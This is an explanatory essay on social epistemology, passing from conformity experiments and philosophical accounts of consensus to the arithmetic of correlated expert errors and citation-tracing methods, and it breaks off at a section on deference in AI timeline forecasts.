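# How to tell evidence-driven consensus from social conformity in expert communities

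## What makes a consensus evidence-driven or conformist

An expert consensus is wide agreement on a claim among the people who have studied it most. Courts, health agencies and governments rely on it because few outsiders can check the research themselves. That works only if research produced the agreement. Experts can also agree because they trust the same few colleagues, because dissent would hurt them, or because people who disagree never joined the field. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have developed methods for telling these cases apart, and the same question now arises about expert views on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

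Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 toxicologists, 95 say a certain solvent causes cancer. The 95 in the first group reached this conclusion in separate laboratories, some working with animals, some with patient records and some with cell cultures. In the second group, the director who controls most of the funding announced the answer years ago, and two doubters lost their posts.

If the solvent had been harmless, the separate laboratories would probably have found little, and the majority would have shrunk or never formed, but the director's group would still have reported 95.

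### Four sources of agreement

A consensus is evidence-driven when it exists because its members, or the people they rely on, weighed observations or arguments that bear on the claim, and when it would weaken if the evidence changed. Experts who work separately can still make the same mistakes. For example, laboratories that all use one faulty test will tend to err together.

Deference means adopting a view because someone who seems to know better holds it. A cardiologist who accepts a statistician's verdict on a drug trial is deferring sensibly, but the cardiologist's agreement adds no new evidence about the drug. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated this with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers give an outsider no more reason to believe something than the guru alone does.

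Conformity is adopting or voicing a view to gain approval or avoid a social cost, whatever its truth. Selection works differently, because nobody has to change their mind. People who find a field's central claim plausible apply to work in it, people who find it silly go elsewhere, and some doubters leave. The members who remain may agree almost completely without ever having influenced one another. (Selection can be harmless. An entrance exam in statistics also changes who is in the room.)

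Agreement should break down differently depending on what caused it. Agreement based on evidence should weaken when contrary evidence appears. Agreement based on deference should shift when the trusted person changes position, and conformity should fade when dissent becomes safe. Agreement that comes from selection should drop when a survey includes people who left the community or never joined it.

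### Pressure and information in the laboratory

The best-known demonstration of conformity is a series of experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he placed one student in a group with others, usually seven to nine, who were secretly following instructions. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The 123 students tested this way answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials, compared with an error rate of 0.7% among 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else. Of the 123, 24% never gave in, while a little over a quarter gave in on eight or more of the 12 trials. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that later repetitions in North America found somewhat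 less conformity than in the 1950s, but still a good deal of it.

The errors in Asch's experiment could come from two motives. A student might go along with the group to avoid looking odd, or because eight people seem more likely to be right than one. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) gave these motives the names psychologists still use. Normative influence leads a person to meet other people's expectations, while informational influence leads them to treat what others say as evidence about the world. When a group reaches consensus, normative influence produces conformity and informational influence produces deference.

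To distinguish the two, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with 101 students and varied the social setting. Each student faced 24 trials in which the majority gave a wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the others made 7.08 errors on average, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. The experimenters told a third set, also behind partitions, that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Despite the incentive to be accurate, these students averaged 12.47 errors, about twice as many as the other students behind partitions. Seven of the 15 students in that condition mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the others.

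The 5.92 errors behind the partitions matter most for the study of experts. Anonymity removed much of the social pressure, yet students still erred far more often than people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence: the students took three apparently sincere answers as evidence. However, some students had not realised their answers were anonymous, so they probably still felt some social pressure. Each condition also had only 11 to 15 people. Errors fell to 1.38 when students behind the partitions first wrote down their own answer on a signed sheet. Writing it down fixed each student's independent impression, meaning what a person would believe from their own reasoning, before the others could affect it.

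Most questions people ask experts are harder than judging lines on a card. Students erred slightly more often when they had to judge the lines from memory, which suggests that harder questions leave more room for both kinds of influence.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Nobody can rerun a scientific field with its members isolated from one another, so an outsider has to work backwards from the agreement to its cause. The philosopher of science Boaz Miller proposed a way to do this in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). He starts from inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard infers a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three. By the same reasoning, a consensus indicates knowledge when knowledge best explains why the consensus exists.

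The rival explanations for a consensus are luck, misfortune and purpose. Experts may be right by accident, like a person who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. They may be systematically misled, for example by a shared bias. Or they may present themselves as agreeing for practical reasons, as leading American geneticists did in a 1956 report on radiation that hid their differences over safe doses. Miller argues that three conditions, each a matter of degree, together make these explanations unlikely.

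The first condition, social calibration, requires the parties to share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying. Otherwise they may be agreeing to different things. Miller's example is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. One study found that all the delegates could sign it because each party could interpret terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" in its own way. Physicists, by contrast, disagree about what quantum mechanics says the world is like, but they use the same mathematics and derive the same predictions, and Miller concludes that their consensus covers only the mathematics and predictions. The philosopher Steve Fuller also wanted the parties to understand the concepts in the same way, because hidden differences can surface later. On either view, 90% agreement with a vague statement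 in a survey is weak evidence of consensus.

Miller calls the second condition apparent consilience of evidence. Several different lines of evidence must seem to support the same conclusion, and the members must not be ignoring or suppressing conflicting results. Goldman had asked that people reach their views at least partly independently. Miller objects that members of large research teams routinely divide up the work and depend on each other's results, which gives outsiders good reason to trust them more. Variety in the evidence matters instead, because several people using the same method give little more support than one person using it would.

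Stomach ulcers show how a consensus can fail this test. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, physicians agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper had seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and according to standard physiology, bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies sold patented antacids to people who took them for years, and had little to gain from a single course of antibiotics. Supporters of the bacterial theory kept challenging the consensus but lacked the standing to change it until Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium in 1984 and cured himself. Marshall and Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

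Miller requires only *apparent* consilience because scientists have no agreed method for combining evidence of different kinds. In medicine, for example, two versions of the same scheme for ranking evidence can lead to opposite conclusions from the same studies. But if suppression works well enough, the evidence will look consilient and meet this weaker requirement.

This is why Miller adds a third condition, social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Population and chemical studies both support it, and they share no flaw. Then tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The studies' content has not changed, but industry money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A trustworthy consensus would have to include researchers with different funders, smokers and non-smokers, and so on. Miller also wants diversity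 to protect against influences nobody has thought of, and compares it to randomisation in a drug trial. The comparison is loose because people are not assigned to scientific careers at random.

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher of science, disagrees. According to Miller's account in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Stegenga thinks diversity helps but is not strictly necessary. In his view, a field can do without it if it includes all the available evidence and assesses it by strict rules, and too much diversity makes it harder to hold people to those rules. The tobacco case seems to favour Miller, because strict rules apply only to studies that exist, and a single rich sponsor can determine which studies exist. Yet Miller's condition is also hard to apply. It doesn't specify which differences between people matter for a given question, and a critic of almost any consensus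 can name some respect in which its members are alike.

### Belief and acceptance

A consensus need not consist of beliefs. Miller, drawing on the philosopher K. Brad Wray, separates believing a claim from accepting it. Belief is an involuntary feeling that a claim is true, whereas acceptance means taking the claim for granted in one's reasoning, which a person can choose to do for the sake of a goal. Eighteenth-century scientists who studied heat all reasoned in terms of caloric, an invisible fluid, though some thought it was real and others thought it merely a useful device. Miller counts scientific consensus as a form of joint acceptance, and notes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that philosophers of science generally care less about what scientists privately believe than about what they publicly accept for the sake of research.

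A confidential survey can measure belief, while a count of published papers measures acceptance. If the two differ, one possible reason is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. But the gap could also arise because researchers openly use a convenient model that they do not take literally.

### How complete the agreement has to be

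Miller counts agreement as a consensus if it is very wide and dissenters are at the margins. By this standard, there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists deny it. Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher who works on historical knowledge, set a stricter standard in 2003, under which experts have a consensus only if none of them dissents.

This strictness follows from Tucker's explanation of why consensus matters. Tucker (2004) argues in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* that agreement indicates knowledge when the group is uncoerced, heterogeneous and large enough. If members share no interest, ideology or boss, bias can explain their agreement only if many different biases happened to lead to the same answer. Suppose there are ten subgroups, each with its own bias and each 70% likely to end up at the view in question. The chance that all ten do is 0.7 to the tenth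 power, or about 3%, so knowledge looks like a much better explanation.

The size of the group matters for the same reason. *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025) reproduces a passage from Tucker's book in which the four scientists who agree are a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. In the same extracts, Tucker allows more dissent than the 2003 definition does, provided that the dissenters are similar enough for a shared bias to explain their disagreement, as with creationists.

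Miller answers the multiplication argument with an example. If 100 people are each 95% likely to hold a view, the chance that all of them hold it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. Total agreement is improbable whatever its cause, so showing that bias would rarely produce it proves little about the wide but incomplete agreement found in real fields. Miller adds that people who have knowledge may still fail to agree because of rivalry or misunderstanding.

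The reply works only if people already lean heavily the same way. If each of the 100 were as likely to go one way as the other, the chance of 90 agreeing on that view would be almost zero. So the dispute depends on how often unrelated biases favor the same view, and the ulcer case shows only that they sometimes do.

Unanimity may even be weaker evidence for a theory than near-unanimity. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén considers a layperson who knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory and who gives a 1% chance to groupthink, meaning that once a majority formed, virtually everyone else copied it. Without groupthink, each of the 49 experts beyond a bare majority has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. All 49 would then accept a true theory only about 0.6% of the time, while exactly 44 would do so about 18% of the time. Groupthink,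 however, makes unanimity quite likely. Dellsén therefore calculates that agreement among 95 of the 100 experts supports the theory more strongly than agreement among all 100, which supports it about as strongly as agreement among 86.

The figures are invented, and Dellsén excludes questions that experts could hardly get wrong, such as the rough shape of the Earth. Still, the figures slightly qualify the rule that counting the experts who agree cannot show why they agree. An exact count can provide some information about the reason if one knows how often honest experts make mistakes.

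### What a useful measure has to do

An expert's agreement rarely has only one source. A young researcher may choose a field because its main claim already seemed plausible, read a third of the key papers, trust a supervisor about the rest, and keep quiet about one doubt until after a job interview. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that normative and informational influence usually occur together. An investigator can hope to learn how much of a community's agreement each source accounts for.

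Nor does the source settle whether the view is true. In Asch's experiment the majority answered correctly on six of the 18 trials, and on those the students made only three errors in 738 judgments. Anyone who was simply following the group gave the right answer. Miller makes the same allowance: if a consensus does not rest on knowledge, the claim may still be true and individual members may still have excellent reasons for it. Their agreement just gives an outsider no additional reason to believe it. An evidence-driven consensus, for its part, can be false when the evidence available at the time is misleading. (Miller's "knowledge-based" is the stricter term, since it requires the view to be at least approximately true.)

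A measure of consensus therefore has a narrower job, which is to shift the odds between one source and another. It does so only if its result is likelier under one of them. The standard way to express this is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result | evidence-driven) ÷ P(result | conformist)

Multiplying the odds held before the measurement by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose a strong new study contradicts a group's shared view, and an investigator checks whether at least a fifth of the members lower their confidence within a year. If the probability of this is 0.6 in an evidence-driven group and 0.15 in a conformist one, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4. An investigator who began at even odds would end at 4 to 1, or 80%, in favour of evidence. One who began at 4 to 1 against would end at even odds. If fewer than a fifth lower their confidence, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47,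 and an investigator who began at even odds would end at roughly 32%. For the two groups of toxicologists, a count of 95 out of 100 was about equally likely under either explanation, so its ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds.

Each ratio compares only two sources of agreement. Members who defer to a leader who reads the new study will also change their minds, so the same result barely distinguishes deference from members weighing the evidence themselves, and an investigator needs another measure to tell them apart. Ideally, the probabilities come from cases in which the source of the agreement is already known. Asch knew that his students were under pressure because he had arranged it. In a working scientific field, investigators usually have to estimate the probabilities from history, experiments on other people, or judgment.

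## Counting independent judgments

Unlike a guru's blind followers, most experts do some thinking of their own, but they also read the same journals, learn the same methods and talk to the same colleagues. The judgments of a hundred experts therefore provide more information than one expert's judgment, but less than the judgments of a hundred experts working in isolation. When the judgments are numerical estimates, such as the share of exposed workers who will develop cancer, a simple formula gives how much less.

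### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. None of them tends to be too high or too low, and their errors all have the same variance (average squared error), σ². If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average of the n estimates has an error variance of σ²/n.

Now let the errors of every pair of experts have a correlation of r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two experts always err identically. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus all the covariances between pairs. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

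(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of independent judgments, n_eff, is the number of fully independent experts whose average would be just as precise. Their average would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 100 experts count as about 4.8 independent ones.

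When experts' errors are correlated, adding more experts improves the accuracy of their average only up to a limit. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation r. Each error then has a shared part, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging over more experts shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the variance of the average never falls below rσ². The average of 1/r independent experts would have that same variance, so when r = 0.2, a group of any size is no more accurate than five independent experts.

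| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, adding 900 experts of the same kind to a group of 100 raises the effective number from 4.8 to 5.0. Adding just one equally good expert whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's raises it to 5.8, provided that expert's estimate gets more weight than each of the others.

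The formula is a special case of a more general analysis. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose errors follow a joint probability distribution, focusing on the multivariate normal, the bell curve extended to several variables. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". They also found that, with positive dependence, each further source can add rapidly less value for someone making a decision, and even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer.

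### Errors and opinions

The r in the formula is the correlation between experts' errors. The correlation between their opinions is usually much higher, because good experts all track the same truth. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett 2019) gives the example of two students who each answer five-sixths of the questions in a logic exam correctly. They must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have never met.

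Using the correlation between experts' estimates in place of the correlation between their errors can make the count far too low. Suppose 100 experts estimate many different quantities, and the variance of the true values is nine times the variance of each expert's errors. Even if the errors are uncorrelated, any two experts' estimates will correlate at 0.9, because nine-tenths of the variance comes from the true values. Putting 0.9 into the formula would give a count of 1.1 independent experts, when the correct count is 100.

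Experts' answers to a single question can't show how independent their judgments are. If all 100 experts put a risk at around 10%, they may all be accurate or all share one large error. The spread of their answers reflects only the errors they don't share, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount.

Estimating r therefore requires many questions that the same experts answered before anyone knew the results. Those results must now be known, and they must come from a source other than the experts' consensus. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains how an outsider can get such results without becoming an expert. For example, only a specialist could say in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. A layperson can collect such predictions and score them once the results are in.

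A few dozen questions give only a rough estimate of r. Suppose a large panel answers 30 unrelated questions, its errors follow a bell curve, and the estimate is 0.2. The true value could plausibly be from about 0.13 to 0.32, which puts the ceiling between three and eight experts. Adding panel members would hardly narrow this range, because they would all be answering the same 30 questions. The investigator also has to measure errors from zero, because the ordinary correlation coefficient ignores a bias that is the same on every question.

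The hardest requirement to meet is that the scored questions resemble the one at issue. Economists whose errors about next quarter's inflation are nearly independent may still share the same mistaken theory about the next fifty years. Few scored questions exist for rare or distant events, so anyone who quotes an effective number for them has either taken r from easier questions or guessed it.

### What a second believer adds

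For yes-or-no beliefs, Goldman uses likelihood ratios. The ratio now compares how probable an expert's belief is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If expert X accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, X's belief has a ratio of 4. When another expert, Y, agrees, an outsider should multiply the 4 by:

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

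A blind follower of X agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the multiplier is 1 and the total stays at 4. The same is true of someone who agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, if the percentage is the same in both cases. Goldman calls this person a "non-discriminating reflector". Some open dissent in a group therefore does not prove that its members think independently.

If expert Y agrees with expert X, Y's agreement counts as further evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by looking for objections to X's argument that X never considered and accepting the conclusion only after answering them. Y's opinion can therefore add evidence even if Y learned the argument from X.

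Goldman concludes that outsiders often cannot settle a dispute by counting the experts on each side, because the smaller side may be more reliable or less dependent on its leaders. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that outsiders may presume experts' judgments are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because the same third party often influences people in the same field.

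Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that non-independent opinions can add support. Coady holds that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples that make the principle that such opinions add nothing look obvious are unconvincing. Coady finds some truth in the principle in the economics of information cascades, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own information, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Goldman's arithmetic is hard to fault when the multiplier is 1, so the practical question is how many real followers are that undiscriminating.

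Few opinions are worthless as evidence just because they depend on someone else's, according to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Barnett illustrates her 2013 argument with a logic exam on which Anna answers "not-p", Beth answers "p" and Chad copies Beth. If Chad double-checked Beth's reasoning, his agreement clearly adds evidence. If he only satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is still some evidence that she is reliable. If he copied without thinking, Lackey says, he is not Beth's equal as a reasoner, which is reason enough to ignore him without any principle about dependence. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that Lackey thinks only complete dependence could make an opinion worthless. Two specialists who rely on the same new book still bring their own expertise to it, so a layperson has more to go on after hearing from both than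 from only one.

Barnett answers with a deliberately unrealistic case. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says one chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think either sex equally likely, since one method has failed and nothing indicates which. The millions are as rational as Dawn, so Lackey's reason for ignoring Chad does not apply to them. They may also have discovered the method separately and never met, in which case none of them influenced the others.

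Barnett concludes that predictability matters here rather than causation. If an outsider who knew how a group's members form their opinions could have been certain in advance that they would agree, their shared belief counts as one opinion. Two opinions are completely independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both when the claim is assumed to be true and when it is assumed to be false. This definition again relies on the distinction between errors and opinions.

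In the exam, Beth is right five-sixths of the time, so when she answers "p", the probability of p is 83%. If Chad always copies her, it stays at 83%. If Chad is equally good and completely independent, the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36, so their agreement raises the probability to 25/26, or 96%. Between these extremes, suppose Chad copies Beth but has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, and never changes a correct answer. He then agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong. The multiplier is 2, so the odds rise from 5:1 to 10:1 and the probability rises to 91%.

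Barnett's test also accounts for Lackey's point about vetting. Chad's agreement is informative if it reveals that he checked Beth's record and approved. Someone who already knows that he approved learns nothing more from his answer, and would be just as confident in Beth if Chad were ill and missed the exam. In a scientific field, a respected colleague's decision to trust a result may be evidence for that result, but it should be counted only once.

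An opinion can be redundant even when its holder is highly accurate. Suppose Dawn polls three independent friends, each right five-sixths of the time, and adopts the majority answer. She will be right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard all three. A review article's conclusion may be redundant in the same way.

Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett imagines two contrarians, Beth and Chad, who disagree as often as their accuracy allows. Both are right on two-thirds of the questions, and exactly one is right on the rest. They never err on the same question, so whenever they agree, they are right. A milder and more realistic case is a pair of experts with different strengths who seldom err on the same questions. The contrarians' errors have a correlation of −0.2, for which the formula gives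 an effective number of 2.5. That number describes how precise their average is across all questions, and it understates how strong the evidence is when they agree.

### Should experts ignore one another?

Because redundant opinions are worth so little, experts might help outsiders by disregarding their colleagues' conclusions. But a trustworthy colleague's disagreement is relevant evidence, and it seems irrational for an expert to ignore it. Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* resolves this conflict by distinguishing belief from acceptance. A doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results indicate, while keeping a private view based on both for other purposes. Experts may still persuade one another with evidence and arguments, but they should not accept a conclusion merely because a colleague holds it.

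Dellsén claims that this benefits the people who rely on the group, not that it makes any individual expert more accurate. The benefit may not outweigh the disadvantage of slower agreement. To prove this benefit, Dellsén measures a group's dependence by dividing the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. He then compares a more dependent group with a less dependent one, assuming that matched members are equally likely to accept the hypothesis overall and that the groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously if it is true. Under these conditions, unanimous agreement in the less dependent group is stronger evidence that the hypothesis is true.

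Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the algebra but objects to the condition that a more dependent group is no more likely to be unanimous when the hypothesis is true. A more dependent group agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, the extra agreement has to be on falsehoods. The condition therefore assumes what needed proving. Invented figures show how much this condition matters. Suppose a hypothesis has even odds, and the less dependent group accepts it unanimously 40% of the time if it is true and 10% if it is false. That group's agreement makes the hypothesis 80% likely. A more dependent group that agrees 30% of the time overall could be a worse or a better guide. If its figures are 40% and 20%, its agreement makes the hypothesis only 67% likely, but if they are 50% and 10%, its agreement makes the hypothesis 83% likely.

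Dellsén replied to Wright that the comparison applies only once both groups agree, so it doesn't matter that dependence might help a group reach correct agreement sooner. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because the value of an agreement depends on how likely it was to arise if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. Dellsén's measure also tracks opinions when it should track errors. Two experts who have never met, each right five-sixths of the time about a claim with even odds, score 1.44 on a scale where 1 means independent.

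Wright still thinks autonomy is valuable, because groups that examine a hypothesis from a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept it by mistake, and experts who simply acquiesce don't contribute their viewpoints. On this account, autonomy does little good among experts who all think alike. Barnett's millions of chicken-sexers are perfectly autonomous, but their judgments still count as one. Wright therefore also wants groups to include people with different skills and knowledge, which brings the argument close to Miller's demand for varied evidence. Wright's claim about criticism is plausible, but it concerns how groups reason, so it needs evidence from real groups and can't be established by a theorem about probability.

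### When one source is better than two

All these calculations take each expert's reliability as known. When reliability is uncertain, two reports from one source can support a hypothesis more strongly than single reports from two independent sources. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann discovered this using a model that *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes. In this model, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random, saying "true" with some fixed probability.

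Two matching reports from one source can be stronger evidence than one report each from two separate sources when the sources are probably unreliable. Suppose a source has a 10% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source says "true" 30% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If one source says "true" twice, the probability of those reports is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.181 if the hypothesis is true and 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.081 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. If two separate sources say "true" once each, the probabilities are (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3)² = 0.137 and (0.9 × 0.3)² = 0.073, and the ratio is only 1.9. An unreliable source would seldom say "true" twice, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable. If each source has a 50% chance of being reliable, two separate sources are stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 19 against 12 for one.

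The result depends on how unreliable sources behave. The philosopher François Claveau replaced the random source with a biased one that always gives the same answer. Repetition then provides no information about reliability, and two independent sources always give more support than one. The biased source seems closer to an expert who will repeat a fixed conviction whatever the evidence. Claveau also reported that when sources are partly independent, making them slightly more independent can weaken the support they give. But Landes found inconsistencies in Claveau's measure of partial independence, and the effect disappears under Landes's proposed replacement. The original result about one source and two still holds in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

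### The same correlation from different causes

Even a well-measured r does not explain why experts' errors are correlated. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, consider two doctors who give a patient the same diagnosis. They may have read the same test results, they may have had similar training, or one may have told the other what to think. Each of these can produce the same correlation, but their consequences differ when circumstances change. If a laboratory had mixed up the samples, a new test could correct two doctors who relied on the results, but it might not change the mind of a doctor who was only repeating a colleague.

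Two fields can therefore have the same effective number of 4.8 even if members of one rely on the same flawed data set while members of the other are afraid to contradict their director. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out how the members came to their views, for instance by asking them whom they defer to. If there are only a handful of sources, the investigator can then represent the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and each variable has a table of probabilities. Pilditch and colleagues argue that existing networks of this kind fail once the sources also talk to one another across even a small social network, and that faster computers would not help because the problem is what such diagrams can represent.

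## Tracing reasoning back to its sources

Twenty experts who give the same answer may be relying on twenty separate sources or on one. An investigator can find out by asking each expert for their reasons and tracing those reasons back to the original observation or argument. Few people do this unprompted. Yousif, Aboody and Keil found in *Any consensus will do* that people fail to distinguish a true consensus, in which the sources reached a conclusion separately, from a false one, in which they all repeat a single source.

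### The procedure

1. Ask each expert, separately and in writing, for a conclusion and the reasons behind it before the group discusses the question. After a discussion, people tend to give each other's reasons. (Some expert panels already collect written rationales, which are useful here if the members wrote them beforehand.)
2. Break the reasons into premises, meaning statements that could each be true or false on their own, and ask which of them the conclusion depends on.
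3. Record where the expert got each premise. It may come from their own measurements, a publication or a colleague, or they may not remember.
4. Draw a graph with a point for every person, publication and data set, and an arrow from each point to whatever it relies on. When an arrow leads to a publication, read it and follow its sources too.
5. Count the points where the arrows end, treating two of them as one if they use the same data. Arrows that only run in a circle, because two experts each rely on the other, lead to no evidence at all.

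Suppose twenty geologists all expect a coastal city to sink by about half a metre by 2100. Their reasons lead to three original analyses:

| Reason given | Geologists | Original analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A review article | 11 | Satellite study |
| A senior colleague, who had read the review | 5 | Satellite study |
| A computer model of groundwater pumping | 3 | Groundwater model |
| Measurements from boreholes | 1 | Borehole study |

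A poll of the geologists is worth less than the three analyses, because it counts the satellite study sixteen times. Suppose the analyses are equally precise, their errors are unrelated and have variance σ², and each geologist repeats the figure from the original source. The average of the twenty answers then gives the analyses weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so its error variance is:

(0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²) × σ² = 0.665σ²

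The effective number of independent judgments is 1 ÷ 0.665, or about 1.5. Ignoring the geologists and averaging the three analyses directly would give three.

Breaking the reasons into premises can reduce the count further. If the modellers had adjusted their groundwater model until it matched the satellite readings, a fault in those readings would mislead 19 of the 20 geologists. A graph of only people and papers would not show this shared dependence on the readings.

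The graph should also show who checked a source and who accepted it without checking. If four of the sixteen geologists reran the satellite analysis and looked for mistakes, their agreement adds some evidence even though their arrows lead to the same source as everyone else's.

### A belief about muscle disease

References in published research show much of who relied on whom. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, used them to trace a belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this view.

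Greenberg, a neurologist, screened 766 papers and found 242 that discussed whether beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from are abnormally present in the patients' muscle. He extracted every statement on the question and the 675 citations attached to them. He then sorted the papers by whether they contained primary data on the claim, reviewed other work, reported experiments on animals or cell cultures, or did something else, and marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

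An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages then identified the ten most authoritative papers. All ten endorsed the belief, but only four contained primary data on it. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The most authoritative direct evidence for a belief stated in hundreds of papers therefore came from one laboratory.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of them, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands. In two more, the laboratory behind the supportive papers reported that two of the molecules also appeared in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so their presence was not specific to this one.

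Greenberg attributed the belief's authority to three distortions. The first was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflicted with the belief. Of the 214 citations to the ten papers with primary data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% went to the six critical ones.

Amplification happens when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive citation paths, the chains of citations linking one paper to the next, grew 777-fold to 220,553. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. The path count exaggerates the growth because paths multiply. For example, a review that cites four papers and is cited by fifty creates 200 two-step paths. The sevenfold rise in citations is a better guide to how often researchers repeated the claim.

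Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. For example, 27 papers stated, with varying confidence, that beta amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear. Of the 37 citations given for this claim, nine led to papers that did not address the timing, and others led to papers that offered it only as a hypothesis. In another study, researchers found no beta amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirmation of the belief.

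To test how much citation bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every statement supporting the belief also acknowledged the equivalent critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then gained authority. This suggests that selective citation made the question look settled, but it does not show that the belief was false, which Greenberg did not test experimentally. He also had to interpret what each passage meant, and other readers might interpret them differently.

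The citations also don't show why authors omitted the critical data. No review article mentioned the data, so many authors may never have heard of it. Negative results also spread poorly because even the people who found them have little more to say about them. But authors who were afraid to contradict a leading laboratory would have produced much the same pattern. An investigator could ask authors who omitted the critical papers whether they knew of them.

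Greenberg's method requires a lot of reading. *Micropublications* proposes a machine-readable format that links each claim to the statements, data and methods supporting it, which would let software build such networks with less work.

### Whom forecasters said they deferred to

Unpublished beliefs leave no references to trace, so an investigator has to ask people about them. One attempt concerned AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do most human work. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quoted a date had formed their own view. If so, they might be treating one another's dates as separate evidence when all of them came from the same ten or so people. That would make the community too confident, and groups who talked mostly among themselves might converge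 for no good reason.

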